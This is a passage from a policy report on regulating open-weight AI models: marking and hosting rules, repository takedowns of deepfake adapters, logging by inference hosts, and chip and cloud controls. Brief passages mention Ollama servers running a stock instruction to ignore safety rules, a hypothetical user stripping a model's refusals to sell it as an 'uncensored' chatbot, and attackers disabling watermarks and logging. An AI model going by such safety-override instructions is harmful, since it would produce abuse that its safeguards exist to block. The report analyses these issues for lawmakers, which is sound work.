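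The Act's definition of a generative system includes text models, but its disclosure duties cover only images, video and audio, as the legal site LexBlog points out. A text model never "places disclosures" under the Act, so the ban, read literally, could require repositories to remove every text model. The legislature cannot have intended that, so it makes more sense to read the ban as covering only systems that section 22757.3 requires to mark their output.

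### Can bare weights place a disclosure?

Section 22757.3 now requires a disclosure only "to the extent it is technically feasible". The disclosure must convey five facts, either directly or through a link to a permanent web page. A watermark in the weights can identify the model for a look-up page. For example, a 48-bit signature in an image model's decoder can distinguish about 281 trillion models, more than enough for this purpose. But the weights are fixed, so every picture carries the same signature.

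| What the disclosure must convey | Can a fixed signature in the weights supply it? |
|---|---|
| Name of the provider | Yes, through a look-up page |
| Name and version of the system | Yes for the original release, but a modified copy may still carry the old version |
| Time and date of creation or alteration | No, because the weights have no clock |
| Unique identifier | Only one that is the same in every picture |
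| Whether the system created or altered the content | Only if the model does just one of the two |

The Act doesn't state whether the unique identifier must identify the picture or the system. Morgan Lewis reads the earlier version of the Act as requiring the disclosure to identify the content uniquely, which a fixed signature cannot do.

The program that runs the model can supply all five facts, so a download that includes such a program can place a full disclosure if the user runs it. The disclosure must also be "permanent or extraordinarily difficult to remove or tamper with", but no program can guarantee that on a machine the user controls.

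*SB 1000 everyone is a covered provider now* says that either the feasibility clause excuses open weights entirely or it becomes illegal to publish them in California. But the phrase "to the extent" allows a middle position. A developer would have to add marking code to a release and switch it on by default, because that is feasible, but the clause would excuse the developer from preventing users from deleting the code. A repository could then check whether the code on a model's page marks pictures when someone follows the instructions.

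That reading works less well for the many uploads that consist only of weights. Their uploaders could argue that the ban doesn't cover a bare file because it is not a "system". The statute offers some support for this, since it refers to the weights *of* a system, as if they were only one part. But the legislature defined a hosting platform as one that offers source code or weights. If neither counted as a system, the ban would apply to almost nothing, and courts try to avoid interpretations that leave a law without effect. An adapter is harder to classify, for the same reason as under the EU's nudification ban.

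A mark must also be one that other websites can read. From January 2027, large online platforms in California must detect information about the origin of content and show it to users. Under AB 2713 (CalMatters, 2026), they need not act on information that does not follow or work with widely adopted standards. A watermark that only its developer can detect would therefore be of little use to social network users, even if it came with every copy of the weights.

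### Notice and removal in the EU

EU law does not require repositories to check whether models mark their output. The Commission's reason for not treating social networks as deployers also applies to repositories. A repository that stores a model under its developer's name is not the model's provider.

The Digital Services Act governs what a repository must do about illegal files. Under Article 6, a hosting service is not liable for what its users store if it has no actual knowledge that the material is illegal, or if it quickly removes or blocks the material once it knows. Article 8 bars governments from imposing a general duty to monitor everything on a service. Article 16 requires every hosting service to let people report illegal content. A valid report explains why the material is illegal and where it is, but it counts as giving the host knowledge only if a diligent host could recognise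 the illegality without a detailed legal examination.

The AI Act's marking duty covers systems, not bare models, so publishing the weights of an unmarked image model is generally lawful, and a repository that received a report about them would have nothing illegal to remove. The same file could lead to a penalty in California.

An adapter trained to undress people is more obviously harmful, but a report citing the EU's nudification ban may still not give the repository knowledge of illegal content. Whether such a file counts as a "system" under the ban is disputed, and the Digital Services Act does not expect a host to carry out the detailed legal examination needed to decide. A report would be stronger if it relied on clearer national law or concerned a finished undressing app on the same site. A repository can also remove the adapter under its own terms without settling whether it is lawful.

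The EU's new Product Liability Directive lets people injured by a defective product claim compensation without proving that the manufacturer was careless. It applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026 and treats software, including AI systems, as a product. But the directive excludes free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity, so it does not cover a hobbyist who posts a model. A company that builds such a model into a commercial product can still be liable if that product is defective.

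The directive is in any case a poor fit for output duties. It compensates for death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damaged property and lost private data, but not for an invasion of privacy alone. A person who finds a fake nude of themselves online would need to show both a recognised psychological injury and that the product was defective, a term that doesn't naturally describe an undressing adapter that works as its maker intended.

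### Immunity under Section 230

In the United States, Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act protects online services much more strongly than EU law does. It bars treating a service as the publisher or speaker of information that someone else provided, and it bars states from imposing liability that conflicts with this rule. Since a federal appeals court decided *Zeran v. America Online* in 1997, courts have generally applied the protection even when the service knew about the material. A US host therefore usually keeps its immunity after receiving a report that could end it in the EU.

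California's hosting ban is therefore open to challenge. It penalises a site for making somebody else's file available, and the site can comply only by removing the file, which is a typical publisher's decision. Courts have applied Section 230 to software as well as to words. In *Ginsberg v. Google* (2022), a federal judge in California rejected an attempt to make Google remove the messaging app Telegram from its Play Store.

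The state could answer that weights are a working product and that the ban regulates trade in products. It might cite *HomeAway v. Santa Monica* (2019), in which a federal appeals court upheld a city rule against processing bookings for unregistered holiday lets. But the court stressed that the rule did not require the websites to monitor or remove listings. California's ban does require removal once the host knows, so the case helps a repository at least as much as the state. If a court struck the ban down, the rest of the Act would survive, because AB 853 makes each of its provisions severable.

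Section 230 has exceptions, including one for federal criminal law, so a repository that knowingly distributed child sexual abuse material could be prosecuted. Congress can also impose new duties. Since May 2026, the federal Take It Down Act has required platforms that mainly carry users' content to remove intimate images shared without consent within 48 hours of a valid request. The act covers images, including AI-made ones, but it does not clearly apply to an adapter, which is a file of numbers that can produce such images. A victim can therefore have each image removed while the adapter that made it stays online.

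California has also legislated on sexual deepfakes. According to MultiState's *California's Newsom to Decide on AI Safety Bill, Again*, AB 621, then awaiting the governor's signature, would make a service liable for allowing such content. O'Melveny's *California Continues its Push to Regulate AI* (2025) lists new protections against deepfake pornography among the laws he went on to sign. A repository could raise Section 230 against such a state claim too, though the defence would be weaker if the site had helped to create the material.

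### What repositories have removed

Repositories also have their own rules, which can be stricter than the law. Hugging Face's content policy forbids sexual content made without the consent of the people it depicts. Civitai long allowed adapters that reproduced a real person's face while forbidding users to post sexual images of real people. A user can easily get round such a rule by downloading the face adapter, combining it with a pornographic model at home and never posting the result on Civitai.

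In *Deepfakes on Demand* (2025), Will Hawkins, Brent Mittelstadt and Chris Russell of the University of Oxford analysed the descriptions and tags of models on Hugging Face and Civitai and identified almost 35,000 downloadable variants made to depict identifiable people. Most were on Civitai. People had downloaded the variants almost 15 million times since November 2022, an average of about 430 times each. About 96 per cent depicted women, who ranged from world-famous celebrities to Instagram users with fewer than 10,000 followers. Making such a variant could require as few as 20 pictures and 15 minutes on a powerful home computer.

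The study cannot show how many abusive pictures resulted, because download counts do not measure the number of users and the researchers did not observe what anyone did with the files. Many of the descriptions did indicate a sexual purpose, however. Both sites hosted the files despite their own terms, which suggests that neither was enforcing its rules consistently.

Civitai banned models of real people in May 2025. That month it also lost its card-payment processor, which objected to adult content on the site, and the Take It Down Act became law, so it is hard to separate commercial pressure from legal pressure. Payment companies have unusual influence because they can cut off a site's income within days, without a court deciding whether an adapter is a system. They answer only to their own risk departments, and a processor that objects to adult content in general will make a site remove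 lawful pictures along with abusive ones.

In July 2025, after the ban, the technology news site 404 Media reported that Hugging Face was hosting more than 5,000 models of real people that had previously been on Civitai, about a seventh of the Oxford total. The rest may have moved elsewhere or gone offline, and nobody seems to have counted them. AI Forensics later found that hardly any image tools on Hugging Face had moderation, which suggests that much of the enforcement still depends on someone complaining.

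### Copies beyond a repository's reach

A repository can recognise an exact copy of a banned file by comparing digests, which are short strings computed from a file's contents. But changing a single weight changes the digest, so the comparison misses a banned adapter that a user has merged into a base model or saved at lower precision. If the new file's page does not name the original model, the repository has to run the file to find out what it does.

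Many programs fetch models from Hugging Face automatically by name, so removing a popular model can disrupt them. When Runway deleted its page for Stable Diffusion 1.5 in August 2024, programs that relied on the page could no longer fetch the model from there. But other users had copies, and a mirror soon appeared on the same site under a different name. The licence still allowed users to share the model, so Hugging Face had no reason to remove the mirror.

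Peer-to-peer networks distribute weights without a repository. BitTorrent users download pieces of a file from one another, and a short text link is enough to find the pieces. The weights of Meta's first Llama model leaked this way in March 2023, and the French company Mistral has since used BitTorrent for official releases. California's definition covers a website or application that makes weights available for download. A page that carries only a link stores no weights, and the individual users who share the pieces have no site to shut down.

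A Californian court may struggle to reach the companies that run foreign repositories. Alibaba, for example, runs ModelScope, a Chinese counterpart to Hugging Face. If Hugging Face removed a model to comply with Californian law, the model could remain on ModelScope, where anybody who knew its name could find it by searching. If Hugging Face instead blocked Californian visitors, the block would be no harder to evade, since a virtual private network makes a visitor appear to be somewhere else.

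These routes matter less for people who don't know they need them. Someone who wants to put a friend's face on a film poster will probably take whatever the first repository offers, including any marking code, but someone determined to make forgeries can find a mirror in an evening.

### Should commercial distributors be liable?

There is a practical case for putting duties on the sites, because a few repositories handle most downloads, have addresses and bank accounts, and know which files are popular. LexBlog quotes a legislative analysis of AB 853 that makes a similar argument about cameras, saying that the limited number of manufacturers makes enforcement "more feasible". Repositories may also profit from what they host, through subscriptions or the sale of computing time, so it seems fair for them to bear some of the cost of the harm.

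Lawmakers could limit such a duty by borrowing from the EU's product liability rules, under which a distributor can become liable if it fails to name the manufacturer, or its own supplier, within a month of a victim's request. A repository under a similar rule could avoid liability by identifying the uploader, which would give a victim somebody to sue without requiring the site to judge every file. The rule would also end anonymous uploading to the site worldwide. Some researchers have good reasons to stay anonymous, and the most abusive uploaders would move to other sites.

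Critics of the Californian approach fear that it will make open publication too risky. Derek Slater argues in *Supporting Openness & Safety* (2026) that such rules often assume one company develops a product and controls what happens to it later. He writes that the changes to SB 1000 show that legislators will listen, but that open-source projects often lack the legal and technical staff to take part. When AB 853 was still a bill, the Consumer Technology Association, an industry group, objected that it legislated before the tools for compliance were widely available. The objection has more force now that the marking duty applies to developers of any size. A laboratory that publishes a model for drawing birds has no compliance department, and a repository that earns nothing from the model but risks $5,000 over it has a strong reason to take it down.

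The strength of the objection depends on the file. Removing an adapter that undresses a named woman, after she complains, barely affects research and makes the file harder to find, even if copies survive. Removing every unmarked image model would take away a large share of the open models that people study and build on. California would gain marked pictures mainly from people who leave the default settings alone. A rule requiring marking code to be switched on at release would reach most of those people without making repositories remove anything.

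## Logging and the companies that run open models for others

A model repository can record downloads but not what people do with the files afterwards. Only the program that runs the model can log its use, and whoever controls that program can switch the logging off. The logs an investigator could request therefore exist mostly where a company runs an open model as a service.

### High-risk systems under the AI Act

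The EU's AI Act requires logs only for high-risk systems, such as AI that ranks job applicants, assesses credit or helps the police. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12*, providers must build these systems so that they can record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The records must help people notice when a system has become risky or changed substantially, and monitor how it works in use.

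Article 12 specifies the contents of the log only for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces from a street camera against a police database. The log must include the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that produced a match and the identity of the people who checked the result. For other high-risk systems, the provider has to work out which events to log.

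Two further articles require companies to keep the logs. Article 19, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs*, applies to providers. Article 26(6), set out in the European Commission's *Article 26*, applies to deployers. Providers and deployers must keep logs only "to the extent such logs are under their control", and for at least six months unless other EU or national law, particularly on data protection, provides otherwise.

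Suppose a software firm uses an open-weight language model to build a tool that ranks job applicants. If the firm runs the tool on its own servers, it controls the logs and must keep them. If an employer installs the tool on its own computers, the employer must keep the logs instead. The developer of the language model never sees the applications, so it has no logs to keep.

The firm might instead rent the model from an inference host. The host would process every CV, but it would usually be neither the provider nor the deployer of the recruitment tool, so neither article would require it to keep a record. But Article 25 requires the firm and its supplier to agree in writing on the information and technical access the firm needs to comply, which could include records.

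Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) confirms that, as with marking, an open-source licence does not remove logging duties and private users do not have them.

None of these logging rules applies yet. The National Law Review reports that the July 2026 amendment to the Act moved the start date for uses such as recruitment from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For AI built into regulated products such as medical devices, the rules start on 2 August 2028.

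Even then, the rules will not cover an ordinary chatbot or image generator, because these are not high-risk. If the hobbyist who forged a picture of the mayor had used a commercial image service instead of a home computer, the AI Act would not have required the service to keep any record of the request.

### Optional logs in the EU Code

The EU's Code of Practice on marking treats logs as an optional extra. A provider can store what its system produces and later check whether a disputed text matches a stored output. Bontcheva and colleagues suggest this mainly for text and consider fingerprints more suitable for pictures and sound.

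A signatory that chooses to log may record only output, and must let users see its logging policy and control what it stores and for how long. It must also respect the protection of journalists' sources and delete the logs once they have served their purpose. The Code explicitly creates no general commitment to log, monitor or retain prompts.

Such a log could confirm that a service made a picture without revealing who asked for it. A forger could also use the controls that the Code gives users to ask the service to store nothing. The Code's logs are meant to identify AI content, so they will seldom help trace an offender.

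### China's log in exchange for a label

In China, a service may supply output without a visible label at a user's request. A film studio, for example, might want a generated street scene without a notice across it. Under Article 9 of the labelling Measures, as translated in AGORA's *Measures for Labeling of AI-Generated Synthetic Content* (2025), the service's contract must first make the user's labelling duties and responsibility clear, and the service must store the relevant logs for at least six months.

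The exception covers only the visible label, so the file's metadata must still identify the provider and carry a reference number. Article 9 doesn't specify what the logs must contain, but they would be of little use unless they linked the unlabelled file to the customer. Since January 2023, earlier Chinese rules on "deep synthesis" services have required providers to verify users' identities and keep logs.

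The Measures' logging rule binds only online services. A service must log the studio's request, but the studio can make the same scene without a label or a log by downloading an open model and running it itself.

### What a host can do with somebody else's model

An inference host can add a watermark to the output of any open text model it runs as the text is generated. Fine-tuning wears away a watermark built into the weights but not this one, which is useful because customers often rent altered models. Fireworks, a large host, says more than 95 per cent of its traffic comes from models specialised on customers' own data, according to Constellation Research's *Open-Weight Models Are Gaining Ground in Enterprise AI*. A host can also stamp and sign pictures while keeping the signing key on its own servers.

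Customers cannot delete a host's filters, and the host sees many requests together. One request for a polite email from a bank looks innocent, but 10,000 from one account in an afternoon look like a phishing campaign, and the host can close the account. A customer can still avoid these controls by downloading the model or moving to a less careful host.

A prompt can pass through several companies before it reaches the host. *State of AI* (Aubakirova and Midha, 2025) describes OpenRouter, a service that routes requests from more than five million developers to over 60 model providers. If someone uses an app whose maker buys access through OpenRouter, the request involves three companies. The host may know only OpenRouter, OpenRouter knows the app maker, and the app maker knows the user. To trace a forged letter back to the user, an investigator needs all three to have kept records that can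 be matched to each other.

The same model can also behave differently from one host to another. Li, He and colleagues (2026), in *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?*, examined hosted open models using request logs, test calls and speed measurements from late 2025. They argue that a customer is buying a particular company's service, which has its own model variant, text limit, price and reliability, and changes over time. The same reasoning applies to safeguards, although the paper does not list them. An inspector who finds a watermark in one host's output cannot assume that another host's output has one, even if both advertise the same model.

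### What hosts ask of customers

Hosts generally forbid harmful uses in their terms but do not promise to record them. Amazon, which rents out open models through its Bedrock service, bans illegal and fraudulent activity, and its responsible AI policy bans intentional disinformation and deliberately bypassing safety filters. In 2025, Amazon told customers that automated systems checked for abuse but that Bedrock did not store their prompts or the model's answers. Customers could turn on their own logging, which was off by default.

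Fireworks went further, stating in its 2025 documentation that it did not log or store prompts or output for open models unless the customer opted in. It kept the text in temporary memory while handling the request, and retained figures such as the number of tokens. These policies make commercial sense because a hospital or law firm will hesitate to send documents to a company that keeps copies.

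A host can therefore filter prompts without logging them, since it can check a prompt, refuse it and delete it within a second. It will still have billing records, which might show that an account generated 40 pictures between two and three o'clock. If the police have a forged picture and know roughly when someone made it, those records might narrow the search but would not show which account made it.

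Watermarking could also lose a host customers. A watermark on every answer would slightly alter the text customers receive, and those who objected could run the same model through a competitor. Few hosts are likely to accept that disadvantage unless the law holds their competitors to the same rule.

### How much use goes through hosts

Nobody has a reliable figure for the share of open-model use that goes through hosts. A host can count its own traffic, but nobody can count use on private machines.

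Hosted use is large. Constellation Research reports that Together AI, another host, says it handles more than 400 trillion tokens a month, and that Fireworks says it handles more than 40 trillion a day, or about 1,200 trillion a month. Constellation Research also expects businesses to adopt open models faster than they start running them themselves.

Developers' complaints suggest why they might use hosted services to run open models. In May 2026, SlashData's *Open models lead developer adoption at 79%* surveyed 1,494 developers who add AI to applications, in partnership with Mozilla. Of the 79 per cent who used open models, 51 per cent ran them in production, or about 40 per cent of the whole sample. The most common difficulties included deployment, scaling, maintenance and infrastructure costs, all of which a hosted service handles for its customers. Large companies were barely more likely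 than small ones to run open models in production, so more money and staff do not seem to solve the problem.

Local use is visible mainly when people leave a machine open to the internet. For *Silent Brothers*, security researchers from SentinelLABS and the company Censys scanned the internet for 293 days and found 175,108 machines in 130 countries running Ollama, a program for running models on one's own hardware. Ollama normally accepts requests only from the computer it is installed on, so the owners of these machines had changed that setting. The number of private installations is presumably much higher.

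Most of these machines were seldom online. About 13 per cent of them accounted for nearly 76 per cent of the sightings, and more than a third were seen only once. The number of machines is therefore a poor guide to how much text they produce, and one hosting company's data centre could well handle more requests than all of them combined.

The exposed machines also make it harder to trace logged activity to a person. A stranger can send them prompts without an account, at the owner's expense. Nearly half advertised that their models could use outside tools, so a stranger's activity could appear to come from the owner's home. At least 201 ran a standard set of instructions telling the model to ignore its safety rules. Even if the owner kept a log, it would identify the stranger only by an internet address, which may belong to someone else.

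### Bans at a closed service and attackers who run their own models

The operator of a closed service can use its records to find and ban accounts that are being misused. In August 2024, for example, OpenAI closed a group of ChatGPT accounts that an Iranian influence campaign had used to write comments for social media and articles for websites that posed as news outlets.

OpenAI could review what those accounts had asked for because it ran the model. A company that hosted open models and kept no prompts might have stopped some requests with a filter, but it would have struggled to identify a campaign made up of many requests that each looked harmless. If the operators had run an open model themselves, no company would have had any requests to review.

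Attackers can already get models that run without a hosting company. De Gregorio cites Xanthorox AI, which appeared on darknet forums in early 2025 and was built for cyberattacks and designed to run on private infrastructure. He adds that attacks are hard to trace to a particular open model because the attacker can turn off the model's watermark and avoid logging its use.

De Gregorio also recommends better defences at the target, such as AI that looks for unusual network traffic. These can work even if nobody kept a record of how the attacker used a model.

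### Dividing the duties

Several proposals would spread duties among everyone who handles an open model. De Gregorio argues that marking belongs with the application or system, because whoever runs the weights can bypass a mark the developer added. The AI Act takes the same approach. Özcan and colleagues divide responsibility among builders and enablers, evaluators, and those who implement and enforce safeguards. Their first group is too broad for output duties because it includes both developers and the companies that supply infrastructure. Developers can shape a model but cannot see how people use it. The company hosting the model can see this, though it often had no part in making the model.

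The framework that Tse and colleagues published in November 2026 separates the roles more finely. It draws on work by the Partnership on AI, a non-profit, which lists model providers, adapters, hosting services and application developers as distinct parties. Tse and colleagues argue that each party needs its own internal controls, because the developer's controls do not come with the weights. They regard customer checks and usage monitoring by distribution platforms and deployers as the main means of control left after release. For models of intermediate risk, they would accept release only if both the developer and the hosting platforms take protective measures.

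They also suggest partial substitutes for the logs a developer lacks. A developer that runs its own hosted service can study abuse there for signs of how people misuse the downloaded copies. It can also monitor modified versions that others host publicly and share warnings with other companies. These methods can show a developer what to fix in the next release, but they don't identify an offender on a private machine.

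The framework is voluntary, and no law yet imposes the whole division. The table compares what each party could record with the logging rules in the EU and China.

| Party | What it could record | Logging duty |
|---|---|---|
| Developer or modifier that only publishes weights | Downloads from its own page | None |
| Inference host | Every request and the account that paid for it | None under the AI Act for hosting alone; yes in China if it counts as a provider of a generative service |
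| Application maker | Requests and its own users | EU: high-risk systems, from December 2027 at the earliest; China: yes, including when it supplies output without a visible label |
| Organisation that uses a system on its own machines | Its own staff's use | EU: high-risk systems only |
| Private user | Their own use | None |

Lawmakers who wanted to require logs for ordinary chatbots or image generators would have to decide whether the duty falls on the host or the application maker. A few large hosts handle a lot of traffic, so a duty on them would be easier to enforce, but they would then hold sensitive text from people who have never heard of them. The application maker deals directly with its users and can tell them what it keeps, but it may be a two-person start-up that loses its records or shuts down. A sensible compromise would be for the application maker to keep the users' identities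 and the host to keep only a reference number for each request, so that neither could reconstruct a person's history alone.

### Who answers for a modified model

Tse and colleagues accept that it is "not yet settled" who is responsible when someone modifies an open model for a harmful purpose. Suppose, for example, that a developer publishes a language model that refuses to write threats. An anonymous user removes the refusals and posts the result. A small company uploads this version to a host and sells access to it as an "uncensored" chatbot. A customer then uses the chatbot to threaten a former colleague.

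The customer has probably committed a crime. The small company is the chatbot's provider, so EU law requires it to mark the chatbot's output. The AI Act does not require a chatbot to refuse to write threats. Removing refusals takes too little computing power to make the anonymous user a model provider. The developer included refusals, although it could have predicted that somebody would remove them.

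The host's position is the least clear. The host could argue that it only supplied computing, since the customer chose the model and wrote the prompt. The victim could answer that the host's machines produced the threat and that the host could have filtered it. The EU's protection for hosting services covers information a user provides, and it is debatable whether that includes text a model generates on the host's servers.

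De Gregorio objects to making the developer liable for such cases. He criticises broad standards, such as the "reasonable care" that SB 1047, a Californian bill vetoed in 2024, would have required, because a developer of open weights cannot see or control later use. He thinks such rules quietly favour closed models. His objection is convincing when the harm is a threatening letter, which almost any language model could write, but weaker when the harm comes from a rare and dangerous ability that the developer could have found by testing before release.

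Responsibility could instead depend on what each party knew and could have done. The small company advertised a chatbot without refusals, so it could hardly claim to be surprised by what the chatbot produced. The host would be responsible if it kept serving the company after a credible complaint. This would resemble the rules for repositories, except that a host can stop the model from running on its machines, while a repository cannot delete copies that people have already downloaded. But a host that keeps no records would struggle to check whether the complaint was true.

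### The privacy cost of logs

Prompts can be more revealing than web searches, because people describe their illnesses, paste in contracts and ask for advice about their marriages. Many people choose open models to avoid sharing such material. Tse and colleagues list privacy among the benefits of open weights, since an organisation can keep sensitive data on its own premises. A general logging duty would reduce that benefit for everyone who rents an open model.

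Stored logs can also leak. In January 2025, the security firm Wiz found an unprotected database belonging to DeepSeek, the Chinese developer of popular open models. It contained more than a million lines of logs, including users' chat histories. Chats with DeepSeek's models that people ran on their own computers were not in that database.

If a company keeps prompts for safety reasons, litigants and governments can also ask for them for purposes its users did not expect. In May 2025, a US court hearing the *New York Times*'s copyright case against OpenAI ordered the company to keep chat records it would otherwise have deleted, including chats that users had asked it to delete. The order did not concern misuse by those users.

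A law can limit what a company keeps, with rules like the Code's on output, access and deletion. However, users could not control logs meant to catch them. A host could also store only the prompts that a filter flags. Most customers' prompts would then not be stored, but the filter would miss harmful requests that looked harmless, and it would store some innocent people's prompts by mistake.

A host can also store fingerprints of the output instead of the output itself. It computes a short code from each picture and stores the code with the account number. If the police later bring a forged picture, the host computes its code and looks for a match. A thief who stole the database would not get the pictures, though they could test whether a particular picture was in it. Fingerprints can tolerate resizing and compression, but they work less well for text, which a forger can easily reword. They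 also cannot reveal a campaign that nobody has noticed, because the host has no stored output to read.

A harder objection is that the people a logging duty targets can avoid it most easily. An influence operation with a budget can buy graphics cards or rent from a host abroad, while a patient who asks about a diagnosis will use whatever app is convenient and leave a record. Logs would still catch careless offenders and people acting on impulse, as many harassers presumably do. But nobody has measured this benefit for open models, so lawmakers would be weighing an uncertain gain against a known loss of privacy for everyone else. That is a reason to prefer narrow logging duties for particular risks, such as services that let customers edit photographs of real people, over a general record of what people ask.

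## Cloud computing, chips and models run on private machines

No company keeps a log when a private user runs an open model at home, but the user still needs a machine. The chips in that machine come from a few firms, and people who need more chips usually rent time in a data centre. Researchers and governments have therefore treated computing power as a chokepoint that most users must pass through and few firms control. How useful this is for enforcing labelling, refusal and logging duties depends mostly on how large a machine the model needs.

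### Why computing power looks controllable

The current idea comes from two papers published in 2024. In *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Girish Sastry, Lennart Heim and colleagues argued that AI chips suit regulation because they are physical goods from a concentrated industry. A data centre with thousands of chips is hard to hide because it fills a large building and uses a lot of electricity. Sellers can refuse to supply chips, and a chip that one customer is using is unavailable to anyone else. Authorities can count chips and add up their speed. A weights file is almost the opposite, because anyone can copy it without taking it from somebody else.

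*Governing Through the Cloud*, by Heim, Tim Fist and colleagues, extended the argument to companies that rent out chips. These companies could keep records of their customers, verify some facts about what those customers are doing and cut off those who break the rules, much as banks do.

The market is concentrated. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) cites a count that found public cloud facilities in only 39 countries, and facilities with AI chips in only 30 of those. It also cites an estimate that the United States has about three-quarters of the world's AI supercomputing performance and China about 15 per cent.

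Both 2024 papers were mainly about the largest AI projects. Sastry and colleagues suggested excluding small-scale computing from controls, and warned that badly designed controls could damage privacy and concentrate power.

A cloud company that rents out bare machines knows less than an inference host. The customer installs the model and the software, so the cloud company normally sees the account, the number of chips, the hours of use and the volume of traffic. It can close the account, but it would have to look inside the rented machine to find out whether the customer's pictures carry a mark.

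### Identity checks by cloud companies

In January 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US agency that administers export controls on commercial goods, proposed that cloud companies check who their foreign customers are. BIS presented the plan in *Commerce Proposes Rule to Advance U.S. National Security Interests* (2024) as a way to detect and prevent foreign cyber attacks. According to the law firm Akin's *Commerce Issues Proposed Rule on “Malicious Cyber-Enabled Activities” and Artificial Intelligence*, the duties would also have covered foreign resellers of American cloud services.

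A cloud company would also have had to tell the government when it knew that a foreign customer's business could result in the training of a large AI model useful for cyber attacks. According to the law firm Gibson Dunn's *U.S. Commerce Department Poised to Dramatically Expand Compliance Requirements*, "knowledge" included awareness of a high probability of such training, and officials could infer that awareness from wilful blindness. California's ban on hosting unmarked models has no such definition.

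The proposal has not become law, according to *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, an entry in AGORA's database of AI legislation that relies on a copy from March 2025. The proposal was based on two presidential orders. President Trump revoked one of them, President Biden's 2023 order on AI, in January 2025. That left the other, an order on cyber attacks from the last days of Trump's first term, as a remaining legal basis.

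Even if the rule had taken effect, it would have done little to enforce marking or refusal duties. It covered only foreign customers, and its reports concerned the training of large models. Training an adapter that undresses people in images takes minutes on one graphics card and would not have triggered a report.

The identity checks might have helped in a different way, by revealing who runs abusive websites. A website that undresses people in photographs needs a public server, and many such sites rely on mainstream American companies. If those companies had to verify their foreign customers, a European authority would have a better chance of getting the operator's real name, however little computing the site used. This would apply only to people who offer a service to others.

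In June 2026 two members of the House introduced a milder bill, the Cloud Security Act, which would let cloud companies voluntarily report suspected misuse by foreign adversaries to the Commerce Department, according to IANS's *US Cloud Bill Targets China AI Loophole* (2026).

### Renting chips from another country

Since October 2022 the United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China. Those controls did not clearly stop a Chinese company from renting the same chips in a third country.

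The Remote Access Security Act, which the House of Representatives passed on 12 January 2026, would give BIS power over such rentals. BIS could extend export controls to remote use that might pose a serious risk to national security or foreign policy, according to the law firm Baker McKenzie's *US House Passes Remote Access Security Act*. When senators introduced their version, Senator McCormick's office (2025) published a statement that BIS "has no authority to require a license" when someone trains a model remotely on American chips. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, supports the bill but argues in *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)* that the Senate text defines cloud services too narrowly. The bill was still before Congress on 30 July, according to Freshfields' *Remote Access or Remote Possibility?* (2026).

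A BIS rule in force since 19 November 2026 requires a licence to export or transfer advanced chips if the supplier knows that they will go into a data centre that provides "significant" computing to companies with headquarters in China or other countries under a US arms embargo. The rule uses BIS's existing control over the movement of chips to influence who may rent them. Data centres that already provide significant computing to such companies have until 17 February 2027 to obtain a licence or risk losing future supplies. Law firms are still working out what the rule covers, and Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) calls some of the rule's statements about earlier deployments contestable.

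The threshold is far too high for this to be a rule about individual users. BIS rates a chip by its total processing performance, roughly its speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. The rule applies once the chips' combined rating reaches 12 million. Nvidia's H100, a data-centre chip from 2022, rates about 15,800, so it takes about 760 of them to reach the threshold. A top gaming card from the same year rates about 5,300, so it would take more than 2,200.

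The November rule also deleted the export control category for model weights. BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* had created the category in January 2025 to cover certain advanced closed models, and it never applied to models that anyone could download. BIS had already announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the framework.

### Location checks and locks inside chips

Export and rental rules work only if the chips stay at their recorded locations. Gomes cites a network that smuggled at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips under false shipping documents before the US Department of Justice broke it up in 2025.

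Nvidia announced on 30 November 2026 that it would require smaller cloud companies outside the United States to run Fleet Intelligence, its free monitoring software (Martin, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, 2026). The software covers more than 100,000 data-centre chips and combines data from the servers with the time signals take to travel (EconoTimes, *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations*, 2026).

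The timing method relies on the limited speed of signals, which travel about 200 kilometres through optical fibre in a millisecond. If a trusted server sends a question and receives the reply two milliseconds later, the machine that answered is at most about 200 kilometres away. Its owner can delay the reply to make the machine seem farther away, but cannot speed up the signal to make it seem closer. The method can locate a chip only if no other device can answer in its place.

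Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) reports that Nvidia gave no start date for location verification, and that the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a US research institute, puts its accuracy at about 20 miles at best. That is enough to distinguish a chip in Malaysia from one in China, but it doesn't show what the chip is computing.

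Congress may make tracking compulsory. The Chip Security Act would require the Commerce Department to set rules for tracking exported advanced AI chips, either by location or through inventory checks. Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, agreed on 3 December 2026 to attach it and two related bills to the annual defence bill, according to Faisal's *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (2026). Politico called this a significant endorsement, as quoted in Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). Scott's was the last approval the plan needed, but Congress had not yet passed the package.

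Some researchers want chips to control more than location. Gomes supports FlexHEG (flexible hardware-enabled guarantees), in which secure hardware attached to a chip would check whether the chip's use complies with agreed rules. In attestation, a related technique, the chip signs a statement of what software it is running. Gomes would use attestation to record training runs and limit the computing power available to work that no chip has attested.

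In principle, a government could enforce marking by requiring new graphics cards to run only approved programs, and approving image generators only if they watermark every picture. But image models consist mostly of large multiplications, as do many games and scientific programs, so a card cannot easily distinguish them. It would have to block all software without an approved signature, as a games console does, but people buy personal computers partly because they can run whatever they like. The cards already in people's homes would keep working without any lock.

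Gomes acknowledges that older hardware is a problem, that attestation is difficult on a large scale, and that civil liberties need protection. His proposal is more plausible for a few large data centres, because inspectors could visit them and their owners replace chips regularly.

### What fits on a home machine

A computer can run a model quickly only if its weights fit in fast memory. The memory they need, in bytes, is:

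number of weights × bits per weight ÷ 8

| Model | Weights | Bits per weight | Memory for the weights | Hardware that can hold them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A small voice model | 1 billion | 16 | 2 GB | A recent phone or ordinary laptop |
| A mid-sized image model | 12 billion | 8 | 12 GB | A gaming card with 16 GB |
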